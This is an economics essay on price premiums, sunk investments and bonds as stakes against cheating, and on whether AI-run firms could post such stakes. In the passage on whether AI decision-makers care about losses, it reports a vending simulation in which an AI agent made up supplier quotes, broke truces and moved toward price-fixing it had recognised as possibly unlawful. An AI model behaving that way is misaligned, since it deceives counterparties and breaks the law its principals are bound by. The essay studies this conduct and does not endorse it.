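# Price premiums, sunk investments and bonds as stakes in good conduct, and whether AI-run organizations could be made to post them

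## What a stake in good conduct is and when it works

A stake in good conduct is whatever an organization would lose if it were caught breaking a promise or a rule. It may be future profits from satisfied customers, a deposit held by a third party, or a license that a regulator can revoke. Economists and lawyers are interested in such stakes because a firm that would lose more by cheating than it could gain has a reason to keep its word, even if nobody in the firm values honesty.

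Suppose a client gives a purchasing firm run by AI systems $50 million to equip a group of laboratories with new instruments. The firm could buy reconditioned instruments for $40 million, relabel them and keep the difference. A human contractor tempted to build a warehouse with thinner steel would face the same choice. AI systems already buy laboratory equipment on a smaller scale. *No employees and prototypes within days* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that two founders based in Helsinki have an AI agent coordinating a budget of roughly $500,000 for a new biotech laboratory, and that the agent buys the instruments and instructs the contractors.

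### The basic condition

Defection means breaking a promise or rule for gain. The gain is g, here $10 million, and the stake is S. The detection probability, q, is the chance that somebody discovers the defection, proves it and punishes it. If the client has one chance in two of noticing the swap, and then one chance in two of proving it and collecting, q is 0.25.

A firm that delivers what it promised gains nothing extra and loses nothing. A firm that defects gains g for certain and loses S with probability q, so on average it comes out ahead by g − qS. Defection therefore does not pay when

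qS ≥ g, or equivalently S ≥ g/q.

If the gain from defecting (g) is $10 million and the chance of punishment (q) is 0.25, the stake has to be at least $40 million, because three in four defections go unpunished. A $10 million stake would equal the gain, but the average loss from defecting would be only $2.5 million.

The condition assumes that the firm keeps the $10 million even when the client catches it. If a court also took back the gain, a smaller stake would be enough. The condition also assumes that the firm cares only about average outcomes, not about how risky they are.

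A loss two years from now also deters less than the same loss today. At an interest rate of r, a sum X due in t years has a present value of X/(1 + r)^t, which is the amount that would grow to X by then. If the client needs two years to discover and prove the swap, and the interest rate is 5%, a $40 million loss is worth about $36.3 million at the time of the swap. A quarter of that is $9.1 million, so cheating is profitable again. S in the condition therefore has to be a present value.

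The same arithmetic turns a stream of profits into a single stake. A profit of $2 million a year, starting next year and continuing forever, has a present value of $2 million divided by r. That is $40 million at 5%, just enough to keep the purchasing firm honest, but only $20 million at 10%, in which case the firm would cheat. The stake includes only the profit the firm could not earn elsewhere after its clients left, since that is all it would lose.

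Economists worked out this comparison for dealings in which no court enforces the promise. In Telser (1980), *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, each party ends the relation if and only if the current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, applied the idea to product quality, assuming managers who maximize wealth and "place no value on honesty per se". This assumption is too bleak for many managers, who dislike cheating and might need only a smaller stake. But a client usually can't tell which managers those are, which is a good reason to work out the stake for managers who don't mind cheating.

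### Sorting stakes

Most of the devices in use can be classified by what the stake is and why it exists. In these devices, the stake is either the organization's own future profits or something the organization posted beforehand, by handing money to a third party or getting a third party to guarantee it. The stake exists either because the market creates it or because a rule requires it.

| | The market creates it | A rule requires it |
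|---|---|---|
| **Own future profits** | Repeat customers who pay a price above cost | Profits that depend on a license a regulator can revoke |
| **Posted beforehand** | A deposit or guarantee that a client demands before signing | A bond that the law demands before work begins |

The rows differ mainly in who has to act. When the stake is future profit from customers, nobody has to seize anything, because the customers hear about the reconditioned instruments and buy elsewhere. With a posted stake, someone else already holds the money or has promised to pay it, but a person or a procedure still has to decide that the client should get it. The license is a mixed case, because the firm loses future profits, but only after an official decides that it should.

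The columns differ in whose losses the stake covers. A client who bargains for a deposit will think of its own losses. If the reconditioned instruments leak and injure a technician in the next building, that technician never had a chance to bargain. A rule can require a stake on the technician's behalf, but whoever writes the rule has to guess the amount, which the parties to a contract would have worked out for themselves.

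Some devices fit the table less neatly. A firm that spends heavily on equipment it could never resell has paid beforehand, but no third party holds the money. If it defects, the firm loses the income the equipment would have brought in, so the investment belongs with future profits. Minimum capital is harder to classify because a rule requires the money and it isn't future profit, but the firm keeps it in its own accounts.

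### What every stake needs

These stakes deter defection only if the organization has something of value to lose, some party can take it, somebody determines that defection occurred, and the decision-maker cares about the loss. "Cares" here means only that the prospect of the loss changes what the decision-maker does.

The value at risk is S. The chance that defection is discovered, proved and punished is q, which therefore covers both detection and the ability to take S. If the purchasing firm keeps its assets in a country whose courts ignore the client, q is zero and no value of S will help. The formula assumes that the decision-maker cares about losing S but has no term for that concern, so it is easy to overlook. Suppose a purchasing manager who is about to leave the firm pockets the $10 million, and the firm's owner later loses the $40 million. The formula's condition is met, but the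 manager who made the decision had nothing at risk.

### AI-run organizations

An AI-run organization is a firm or other body in which AI systems make most of the decisions, whether or not humans own it. The term does not cover a company whose human managers consult a chatbot.

A few real businesses meet the definition or come close. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems in working businesses, leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run it and manage its two human employees (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). Skyfall AI bought three existing businesses for its system Steve-001 to run. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses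 it acquired* that one of them has raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another's is still 3% below its level at purchase. The Helsinki founders' laboratory is a borderline case, because its agent manages one project inside a company that humans direct.

The law may soon recognize AI-run organizations. A draft Delaware bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company". An AI agent would manage the company, and a single member, either a person or another Delaware entity, would own it. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Legal scholars have proposed a similar entity, the A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run.

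People tend to assume that an ordinary firm of some age and size meets the four requirements, but with an AI-run organization there is reason to doubt each of them.

If Luna cheated its customers and the shop closed, much of the loss would fall on Andon Labs, which signed the three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in all. Other AI-run firms may have less at stake, since The Irish Times describes start-ups that need neither capital nor employees. Low start-up costs also weaken the threat of lost business. Klein and Leffler assume that a firm with a record of cheating cannot return to the same industry under a new name, but an owner who can set up a replacement within days might well try. The Delaware General Assembly's draft would partly address this by requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of capital, set by the Secretary of State, in cash or near-cash. That money would stay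 in the company's own accounts, though, and the draft excludes from "cash" any bank balance pledged as collateral. A company that pledged its deposits to a client would therefore get no credit for them toward the minimum.

A stake also works only if somebody can take it. An artificial intelligence company could be sued in its own name, and a state official could order its dissolution on reasonable grounds to believe that its owner had broken the rules. But Delaware's Secretary of State and fellow writers explain in a Fortune commentary (2026) that the owner would not be liable for the company's debts unless the owner failed to capitalize the company or used it for fraud or a willful violation of law. A client with a $10 million claim against a company that holds $1 million would usually collect $1 million at most. Even when the law holds the humans behind the company liable, they may be abroad,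 hard to find or unable to pay, as the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026).

To establish defection, someone must work out who defected, and Arbel and colleagues write mainly about this problem. They imagine a user who lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the connection has been running through a defense contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the route. Delaware's draft would ease part of this problem by presuming that an AI agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, and by requiring the owner to keep records for at least two years after the test ends. Those provisions help a client who already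 suspects a particular company much more than one who has no idea that the instruments are reconditioned.

Whether the decision-maker cares about the loss is the most unusual of the four questions, because there is little reason to ask it about human managers. Arbel and colleagues argue that a sanction deters a competent AI agent, conscious or not, if on net it gets in the way of the agent's goal. Deterrence therefore depends on what that goal is, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Andon Labs' simulation of competing vending businesses, the model Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, broke 11 truces with rival firms and paid customers only $8.54 across six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also recognized at one point that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but later moved toward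 similar arrangements anyway. An agent that chases profit this hard might respond to a large enough fine, though the simulation rewarded cheating and so is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to penalties. In an earlier Andon Labs project, an agent running a real vending machine in Anthropic's offices at first lost money and let staff goad it into steep discounts, as Observer recounts. An agent that gives up its margin because customers ask may not care much about losing a deposit either.

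### The last transaction

Future business stops working as a stake when both sides know the date it will end, but a posted stake can still work. Suppose the purchasing firm and its clients both know that it will close after its tenth job. On that job the firm has no later profits to lose, so it delivers the cheap instruments however much the client pays, and a client who foresees this will pay only for the quality it can check before buying. With no profit to lose on the tenth job, the firm cheats on the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. Klein and Leffler conclude that no price, however high, can guarantee quality under these conditions. They add that the argument needs a date both sides know. If clients know only that the firm will close someday, a high price may still keep it honest, because on any given job the firm probably has later ones to lose. A $40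 million deposit with a third party doesn't depend on later jobs. A quarter of it is still $10 million on the tenth job, provided that the third party holds the money until the client has had time to inspect the instruments.

Delaware's proposal comes close to the bad case because both sides would know roughly when the last transaction was coming. The owner would have to complete the test within 24 months of registration, and the company would have to disclose the exact date it expected the test period to end before dealing with anyone. Good conduct may not unravel as completely as the model implies, since an owner with other businesses would still have a reputation to protect after the test, and the draft requires the owner to ensure that any continuing duties to clients are met. A client who signed in the final month would still be relying on the owner's concern for that reputation, on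 the courts, and on whatever cash the company had left.

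## How price premiums and sunk investments assure quality

A firm that sells at cost loses nothing when its customers leave, so the threat of losing them does not keep it honest. Klein and Leffler argue that a price premium can keep a firm honest. The premium is the part of the price that exceeds the full cost of producing the promised quality, and it gives the firm a stream of profit that it forfeits if it cheats its customers.

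### Why a firm that sells at cost will cheat

Klein and Leffler leave courts out of their model, so buyers can punish a firm that cheats only by no longer buying from it. They make this punishment as strong as they can by assuming that buyers know which firm made each product, talk to each other at no cost and never forget. If a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period. Buyers also know all prices and what each level of quality costs to produce, but before buying a particular product they can check only that it meets some minimum quality. Any number of firms can enter with the same technology. At first none of them has sunk costs, because they rent their machines one period at a time and can leave without loss.

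Even such perfect gossip doesn't keep firms honest if competition has pushed the price down to the average cost of a high-quality product. An honest firm then makes no profit in any period, so its future business is worth nothing to it. A firm that sells the minimum quality at the high-quality price earns one period of profit and then loses customers who were bringing it no profit. Every firm would therefore cheat. Buyers can work this out, so they refuse to pay more than the minimum quality is worth. This protects them from being cheated, but it also means that no firm makes the high-quality product, even though buyers would gladly have paid its cost.

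When the price rises above cost, an honest firm earns the premium in every period it stays honest. The higher price also makes cheating more profitable, but a cheat collects the premium only until buyers find out. If the price is high enough, the premiums from staying honest are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that consumers pay to get what they were promised.

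Buyers may decide the protection isn't worth the price. If two cheap light bulbs do the job of one good one, people will buy the two cheap ones. But taking more of a bad drug doesn't make up for its poor quality, so Klein and Leffler expect drug buyers to be more willing to pay for assurance.

### The size of the premium

Klein and Leffler let unit costs rise with output, which makes the premium hard to calculate. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* (Rasmusen and Perri, 2001) uses a simpler version in which each firm makes one unit per period at a constant cost. The price is P, a high-quality unit costs c_h to make, a low-quality unit costs c_l, and the interest rate per period is r. Payments occur at the end of each period, and buyers discover cheating after one period.

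An honest firm earns P − c_h every period forever, which has a present value of (P − c_h)/r. A cheat earns P − c_l once, with a present value of (P − c_l)/(1 + r). Honesty pays when

(P − c_h)/r ≥ (P − c_l)/(1 + r).

Multiplying both sides by r(1 + r) gives (1 + r)(P − c_h) ≥ r(P − c_l). The terms in rP cancel, which leaves

P ≥ c_h + r(c_h − c_l).

If the good product costs $10 to make, the bad one costs $6 and the interest rate is 5%, the price has to be at least $10 + 0.05 × $4 = $10.20 to keep the firm honest. At that price an honest firm expects a profit of 20 cents per period forever, which is worth $4 today. A firm that cheats makes $4.20 at the end of the first period, which is also worth $4 today. At $10.10 the profits from staying honest would be worth only $2, and the firm would cheat.

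This is the basic condition, S ≥ g/q, when detection is certain. Here g is the $4 the firm saves by making the bad product, and S is the premium divided by the interest rate. A purchasing firm that does one job a year might be able to save $10 million by relabeling reconditioned instruments. If clients always discovered the swap within the year, the firm would need a premium of $500,000 per job to stay honest, which is only 1% of the cost of a $50 million job.

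The premium is small because discovery is fast. Suppose buyers need T periods to find out. The cheat then earns P − c_l for T periods instead of one, with a present value of (P − c_l)(1 − (1 + r)^−T)/r. Setting this against the honest firm's (P − c_h)/r and rearranging gives

P ≥ c_h + [(1 + r)^T − 1](c_h − c_l).

The only change is that (1 + r)^T − 1 replaces r. With the same costs and a 5% interest rate, delay has the following effect.

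| Periods before buyers discover cheating | (1 + r)^T − 1 | Lowest price that keeps the firm honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | $10.20 |
| 5 | 0.28 | about $11.11 |
| 10 | 0.63 | about $12.52 |
| 20 | 1.65 | about $16.61 |

If a period is a year, a roofer whose bad work shows only after twenty years would need to charge two-thirds more than cost, while a baker whose customers return every month would need a premium of less than two cents on a $10 cake. Klein and Leffler add that a franchise chain can lose business sooner for poor quality, because a customer who gets a bad meal in one town avoids the chain in the next. The premium has to be larger still when buyers might never discover the poor quality.

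These formulas hold the firm's output fixed, so they overstate how well a premium deters cheating. A cheat can often expand, since the bad product is cheap to make. If it can sell k times its usual output in the one period it cheats, the firm will stay honest only if (P − c_h)/r ≥ k(P − c_l)/(1 + r). For k = 10, the lowest honest price in the example rises from $10.20 to about $13.64. If the cheat can sell 21 times as much, no price is high enough, because each extra dollar on the price adds as much to the present value of the profit from cheating as to that of all the profits from staying honest.

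Klein and Leffler regard such cases as exceptional, because most producers run into steeply rising costs long before they reach 21 times their normal output. Their main exception is money, which its issuer can print at almost no cost. This is one reason governments usually supply it. Some AI-run firms may also be able to expand output at little extra cost. A market research firm, for example, could run more copies of its agents overnight. If it started cheating, its sales would be limited by how many new clients it could attract before word got around.

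### Where the profit goes

The premium is a profit, which attracts rivals. In most markets, rivals would undercut the price until the profit disappeared. Here undercutting doesn't work, because a buyer who sees the high-quality product advertised at $10.10 will conclude that the seller means to cheat. The price has to stay at $10.20, so new firms still want to enter.

Klein and Leffler's solution is that firms compete by spending money on things they could not recover if customers left, such as a logo, an expensive sign, or a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. Klein and Leffler call this brand name capital. Firms prefer spending that customers also enjoy, such as the carpet, to pure waste. The spending continues until it uses up the present value of the premiums. A firm that sells a million units a year at $10.20 earns $200,000 in premiums, worth $4 million at 5%. Once it has spent $4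 million on its name, the $200,000 is only an ordinary 5% return, so other firms have little reason to enter the market. The firm would still lose $4 million by cheating.

As with equipment that can't be resold, the prospect of losing future income deters the firm, not the money it has already spent. So a company whose famous name no longer commands a premium has little reason to protect it, however much the name cost.

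#### Machines, leases and shops

Equipment can assure quality just as a sign can. If a machine costs $1 million and would fetch $700,000 second-hand, a firm that buys it stands to lose $300,000 if its customers leave, while a firm that rents it by the month stands to lose nothing. The buyer's normal costs already include an ordinary return on the $300,000, so it can stay honest with a smaller premium or none. Klein and Leffler conclude that a firm may do well to choose a slightly more expensive way of producing if it involves more sunk equipment. Long supplier contracts that the firm can't get out of also help assure quality.

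An AI-run start-up that rents its models and servers by the hour has almost no sunk equipment, so it would need the full price premium. Its customers would also have to believe that it wanted to stay in business to keep earning it.

In franchising, one party can arrange for the other to have something to lose. The franchisor owns or leases the land, sublets it to the franchisee, and has the franchisee pay for the counters, ovens and other fixtures. If the franchisee lets standards slip, the franchisor ends the sublease, and the franchisee leaves behind fixtures that are worth little anywhere else. According to Klein and Leffler, this can remove the need for a price premium. But it also tempts the franchisor to end the sublease on a pretext and keep the fixtures. They acknowledge this danger, which arises whenever one party alone can decide to take the other's stake.

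In other trades, the firm that owns the valuable name does not control quality. The brewer Coors, for example, sold unpasteurized beer that had to be kept cold, but a shop that left it in a warm storeroom would have lost very little. Coors appears to have dealt with this by giving wholesalers exclusive territories and setting minimum retail prices, so that everyone who handled the beer earned a margin worth protecting.

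### Reputation as an early loss

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives the same price without assuming that firms spend money on signs or carpets. A new firm in his model has no record, so buyers will pay it only $6, the cost of making the minimum-quality product. To build a reputation, it must deliver the product that costs $10 to make, losing $4 on its first unit. From the next period on, buyers trust it and pay $10.20. At 5% interest, the premium of 20 cents per period has a present value of $4, so the firm just breaks even. Any newcomer would also only break even, which explains why the premium doesn't attract many rivals.

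In Shapiro's account, early customers receive the money as bargains, whereas in Klein and Leffler's much of it goes to sign-makers and advertising agencies. The two accounts overlap, because Klein and Leffler also count free samples, and early quality better than customers paid for, as brand name capital. Shapiro warns that someone who looks only at an established firm's current profits, and leaves its reputation out of its assets, will think the firm is earning more than a normal return and may wrongly infer that it has market power.

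Minimum quality standards can lower the premium because, in Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), the published version of the work, the premium depends on how bad a product a cheat can get away with selling. Suppose the law bans anything that costs less than $8 to make. The saving from cheating falls from $4 to $2, the premium falls from 20 cents to 10, and people who buy the good product pay $10.10. People who wanted the $6 product can no longer buy it. Shapiro finds that the best standard will generally exclude products that some consumers would like to buy, because everyone else's saving outweighs those consumers' loss.

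The stricter standard hurts firms with good reputations, since a reputation worth $4 is now worth $2. They still stay honest, because the gain from cheating has fallen by as much as their stake. A regulator who can't increase a firm's stake might therefore be able to reduce its gain from cheating. This requires someone to inspect products and enforce the minimum, which Shapiro assumes will happen.

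### Buyers who do not know what things cost

The argument so far depends on buyers knowing that the good product costs $10 to make. In practice, a buyer who sees a price of $10.20 can't tell whether it includes 20 cents of profit or the seller is inefficient. A seller whose own cost is $12 would lose money by delivering the good product at that price.

Klein and Leffler think advertising helps assure quality. A firm can't recover what it spends on advertising, so it would spend heavily only if it expected large premiums later. Visible spending is therefore evidence that the premiums exist, even if the advertisement contains no information about the product. On this theory, a firm should be happy for people to know how much it paid a celebrity, and it doesn't matter whether the celebrity uses the product.

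Rasmusen and Perri accept the idea but argue that it doesn't follow from Klein and Leffler's own model. If all firms have the same costs and buyers know them, buyers learn nothing from an expensive sign. No firm gains by putting one up, and the firms already in the market keep their profits. They have those profits only because buyers happen to trust them. A high price makes honesty worthwhile only for a firm whose customers already expect it to be honest. The model is equally consistent with buyers trusting nobody, in which case a firm that entered would have no reason to make the good product, and buyers would be right to distrust it.

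Rasmusen and Perri repair the argument by letting firms differ in their costs. Suppose efficient firms can make the good product for $10 and inefficient firms can make it for $12, while the bad product costs both $6. At a price of $10.20, an inefficient firm would enter only to cheat once and make $4.20. If buyers deal only with firms that have visibly spent at least $4.20 they can't recover, cheating once is no longer profitable. An efficient firm can just afford this spending, because its future premiums are worth $4 today, the same as a $4.20 payment at the end of the first period. The spending uses up the firm's whole profit, as Klein and Leffler supposed, but it now has the purpose of keeping inefficient firms out.

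The repair fails, as Rasmusen and Perri note, when would-be cheats can make the bad product more cheaply than honest firms can. If a fly-by-night firm can make its worthless version for $2, one dishonest sale brings in $8.20, so the display has to cost at least $8.20, or about $7.81 in present value. The honest firm will never earn more than $4, so it can't afford the display. An AI-run firm with no staff or premises might have this kind of advantage over a consultancy with salaried experts, who cost the same whether the consultancy uses them well or badly. Expensive offices and advertising would then not distinguish the two, even if the consultancy was honest.

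### Evidence on who pays premiums

Rao and Bergen (1992), in *Price Premium Variations as a Consequence of Buyers' Lack of Information*, tested part of the theory by surveying purchasing executives. They contacted 244 through a local trade association, received 149 replies and could use 131. Each executive chose a product or service they had helped buy in the past year, then rated on five-point scales how far the firm paid more than seemed necessary, how much it cared about quality, and how easily it could judge the product before buying.

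Rao and Bergen divided the answers near the midpoint into 58 products that buyers could judge before buying and 73 that they could judge only through use. If premiums keep sellers honest, buyers who care more about quality should pay higher premiums for products they can't judge beforehand. For products they can, they should look more carefully and pay less. The answers fit this pattern. A one-point rise in concern for quality went with premiums 0.20 points higher for products that buyers had to use first and 0.33 points lower for those they could judge beforehand. Premiums were also higher where bad quality took longer to show (0.27 points per point of delay), as expected from the formula with T periods.

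The result on reputation fits poorly with Shapiro's prediction that firms with good reputations collect the premiums. Rao and Bergen's buyers reported paying premiums more readily to sellers with weaker reputations. Rao and Bergen suggest that a well-known seller already risks losing its other customers if it cheats, so it needs less extra money to stay honest. This is consistent with the basic condition, in which a dollar at stake deters cheating equally well whatever its source. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and they had designed the test to look for the opposite effect.

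The survey is modest evidence even where it agrees with the theory. Only about 10% of the executives said their organizations paid premiums. Two of the three main measures were less reliable than researchers usually want, and the analysis explains 24% of the variation in premiums for one group of products and 9% for the other. The survey also relies on buyers' reports of what they pay and doesn't measure what sellers then deliver.

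The market shares that Klein and Leffler cite for aspirin have the same limitation. In 1978 figures, unbranded products had 7% of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin. Many people who say that all aspirin is alike apparently pay more for a brand when buying for their children. This suggests that people pay for assurance when a mistake would be worse, although nervous parents might do so even if the branded tablets were no safer. Rao and Bergen also mention business data in which firms whose products people think are good earn higher profits, but those profits might either keep quality up or result from it. A direct test of the claim about conduct would compare defects or broken promises among sellers who have a lot to lose and sellers who have little.

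### Computing contracts that cut both ways

Sunk spending ties a firm to its business, which isn't always good for the public. The companies developing the most advanced AI systems, though still run by humans, are a current example because they have taken on extraordinarily large sunk commitments.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors it expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure over a decade, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report of September 29, 2026. About 80% of that was either non-cancelable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the computers. If it buys less from Google than it promised, for example, it has to pay Google the difference. The total has since grown to $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, some running to 2045, according to a November 10 filing described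 in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Anthropic is not firmly committed to all of this spending. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) examined the version filed eight days earlier, in which $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. One contract, with SpaceX, is worth up to $120.5 billion, but from March either side can end it on 90 days' notice, so both are much less committed than that sum suggests.

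On Klein and Leffler's reasoning, the binding part of these contracts is a stake. If customers left Anthropic after serious misconduct, it would lose its revenue but still owe the payments. The stake is smaller than the payments, though. Computing capacity is scarce now, and Infobae reports that short-term capacity costs much more than capacity under long contracts. If Anthropic's contracts allow it to resell, it could recover a good part of the money for as long as the shortage lasts. Others would also bear some of the loss, and that share does little to deter Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, relaying an article in Fortune, describes a $63 billion leasing deal in which the chip company Broadcom would cover part of the shortfall if Anthropic defaulted, up to about $43 billion.

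The same contracts make it expensive to withdraw a model for a good reason. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month from a model and spends $90 million a month on the computers that run it. If the developer can cancel the computer contracts, withdrawing the model for safety reasons costs it $10 million a month. If it has to pay for the computers either way, withdrawing the model costs the full $100 million a month, and a developer that kept the model withdrawn for long enough might be unable to pay its debts.

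An opinion article in Common Dreams argues on these grounds that Anthropic's commitments create a powerful incentive against any pause, even one that its own safety researchers recommended. The incentive is real but probably weaker now than it will be later. Infobae reports that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised roughly $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The total is about three times the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The payments then get larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, or about $106 billion a year on average. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17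 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that the money will decide the matter. On the day the shares began trading, he promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing models, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The commentator thezvi, however, concluded from the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. Amodei may well mean what he says, but a promise made before the large payments fall due is limited evidence of what the company will do when stopping would put those payments at risk.

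The prospect of losing revenue can discourage a developer from withdrawing a dangerous product as well as from cheating. Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous flaw in its main product. If it tells the public and withdraws the product, it loses the revenue for certain. If it says nothing, it loses the revenue only if somebody else discovers the flaw. When the two losses are equally large, a bigger stake gives the developer a stronger reason to keep quiet. The stake encourages honesty only if a developer caught concealing a flaw loses considerably more than one that admits it.

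Common Dreams proposes a federal license that would let a regulator order a pause, which no take-or-pay contract (one that charges the buyer a minimum amount regardless of use) could override. If these contracts suspended payment during a pause, a developer could stop without going bankrupt and would still risk losing its business if it cheated. Chip and cloud companies would then bear part of the cost of stopping, and they would presumably charge more for contracts that a regulator could suspend.

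## Why price premiums fail when buyers cannot judge what they received

A price premium keeps a firm honest only if customers leave when it cheats, and customers who never notice the cheating have no reason to leave. A driver who pays for a new gearbox the car didn't need still drives home in a working car, and may recommend the garage to friends.

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before they pay, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, such as car repair, medicine and auditing, which buyers can't judge even after using them. A patient who recovers may never learn whether the operation was necessary, and shareholders who read a clean audit report can't tell whether the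 auditor checked the accounts carefully. Klein and Leffler's buyers, who always discover a bad product within one period, are buying experience goods.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes three ways a garage can cheat. Overtreatment means replacing more parts than the car needs. Undertreatment means doing too little, so the customer pays and the car still doesn't run properly. Overcharging means billing for work the garage never did, such as fitting a new filter. Undertreatment is the easiest to notice, because the other two leave the customer with a working car.

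Doctors' families may be better able than most people to notice overtreatment. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. We would expect this gap if surgeons recommend more operations to people who can't question the advice, though doctors' families may also be healthier.

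### The premium when cheating may go unnoticed

Suppose a firm makes one sale per period, buyers discover cheating in any given period with probability q, and all of them leave once they discover it. As before, P is the price, c_h and c_l are the costs of good and bad work, and r is the interest rate. By cheating for one period the firm saves c_h − c_l. With probability q it then loses its later premiums, which are worth (P − c_h)/r. Honesty pays when

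q(P − c_h)/r ≥ c_h − c_l,

and rearranging gives

P ≥ c_h + (r/q)(c_h − c_l).

If a firm instead plans to cheat in every period until buyers catch it, its profits have a present value of (P − c_l)/(r + q). Comparing this with the honest firm's (P − c_h)/r gives the same lowest price.

If good work costs $10, bad work costs $6 and the interest rate is 5%, the lowest honest price depends on q as follows.

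| Chance of discovery per period (q) | Lowest price that keeps the firm honest | Present value of the premiums at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.20 | $4 |
| 0.5 | $10.40 | $8 |
| 0.1 | $12 | $40 |
| 0.01 | $30 | $400 |
| 0.001 | $210 | $4,000 |

The premium doubles each time q halves, so it grows without limit as q approaches zero. When q is zero, no price is high enough to keep the firm honest, because it keeps its customers whether or not it cheats, and cheating adds $4 to the profit on every sale. In practice the market fails before q reaches zero. If good work is worth $25 to buyers, they will not pay $30 for it, and once q falls below about 1.3%, no price they would accept keeps the firm honest.

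A high price also stops being evidence of quality, because buyers have to know q to interpret it. If they believe q is 1 when it is really 0.5, they will trust a price that is 20 cents too low to keep a firm honest. If they believe it is 0.01 when it is really 0.005, the price needed is $50, and the firm they trust at $30 will cheat them. Buyers of wine would soon discover such a mistake, but buyers of credence goods may go on making it for years. A cheat who charges $30 makes $24 on each sale and can expect to stay in business for about a hundred periods, so buyers who see that price can't tell whether the firm is honest.

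Buyers can also blame an honest firm for bad luck. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studies markets where buyers judge quality imperfectly even after use. He finds that better firms have more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones. A good reputation is still worth having, then, but honesty doesn't fully protect it. Suppose an honest firm loses its business through bad luck with probability f per period, while a cheating firm loses it with the higher probability q. The future premiums are then worth only (P − c_h)/(r + f), and cheating raises the chance of losing them by only q − f. The lowest honest price becomes

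P ≥ c_h + [(r + f)/(q − f)](c_h − c_l).

If buyers blame a dishonest firm with probability 0.1 (q) and an honest firm with probability 0.05 (f), the price needed to keep a firm honest rises from $12 to $18. A surgeon whose patients sometimes die despite good care risks being wrongly blamed in this way. If buyers blame honest and dishonest firms equally often, no premium can keep firms honest.

### Liability and verifiable work

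Theorists have also asked when credence markets can work without a large premium. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out the framework that later experiments use. A buyer has either a big problem or a small one and doesn't know which. An expert diagnoses it at no cost, then provides either a cheap treatment, which solves only small problems, or an expensive one, which solves both. In the basic version, all buyers are alike, and anyone who consults an expert goes through with the treatment. Under these assumptions, either of two conditions is enough to make the market efficient.

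One is liability, which requires the expert to solve the problem. The expert will still bill everyone at the higher price, but buyers expect this and compare experts by that price alone. The expert also has no reason to do unnecessary work, since it is cheaper to bill for the work without doing it. Buyers therefore get the treatment they need, though they may be charged for work that wasn't done.

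The other condition is verifiability, meaning that the buyer can see which treatment the expert gave and pays the price for that one. Suppose the treatments cost the expert $2 and $6. At prices of $6 and $8, the cheap treatment earns $4 and the expensive one $2, so the expert will undertreat. At $6 and $10, both earn $4. Equal margins reduce the gain from defection (g) to zero, so the expert needs no stake. But they only make the expert indifferent between the treatments, and the theory assumes that an indifferent expert is honest.

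Liability for credence goods is often hard to enforce because courts, like buyers, have trouble judging what the seller provided. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court can't easily establish whether a patient is still in pain. The result of a treatment may also depend on what the patient did afterward.

### What human sellers do

Dulleck and colleagues tested these conditions on 936 students. Groups of four sellers and four buyers played 16 rounds. Treatments cost the seller 2 or 6 points, a solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points. Half of all problems were big. The experiment covered all 16 combinations of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with but could not learn how other buyers had fared. Six of the combinations show the main results.

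| Condition | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment of big problems | Share of possible gains realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
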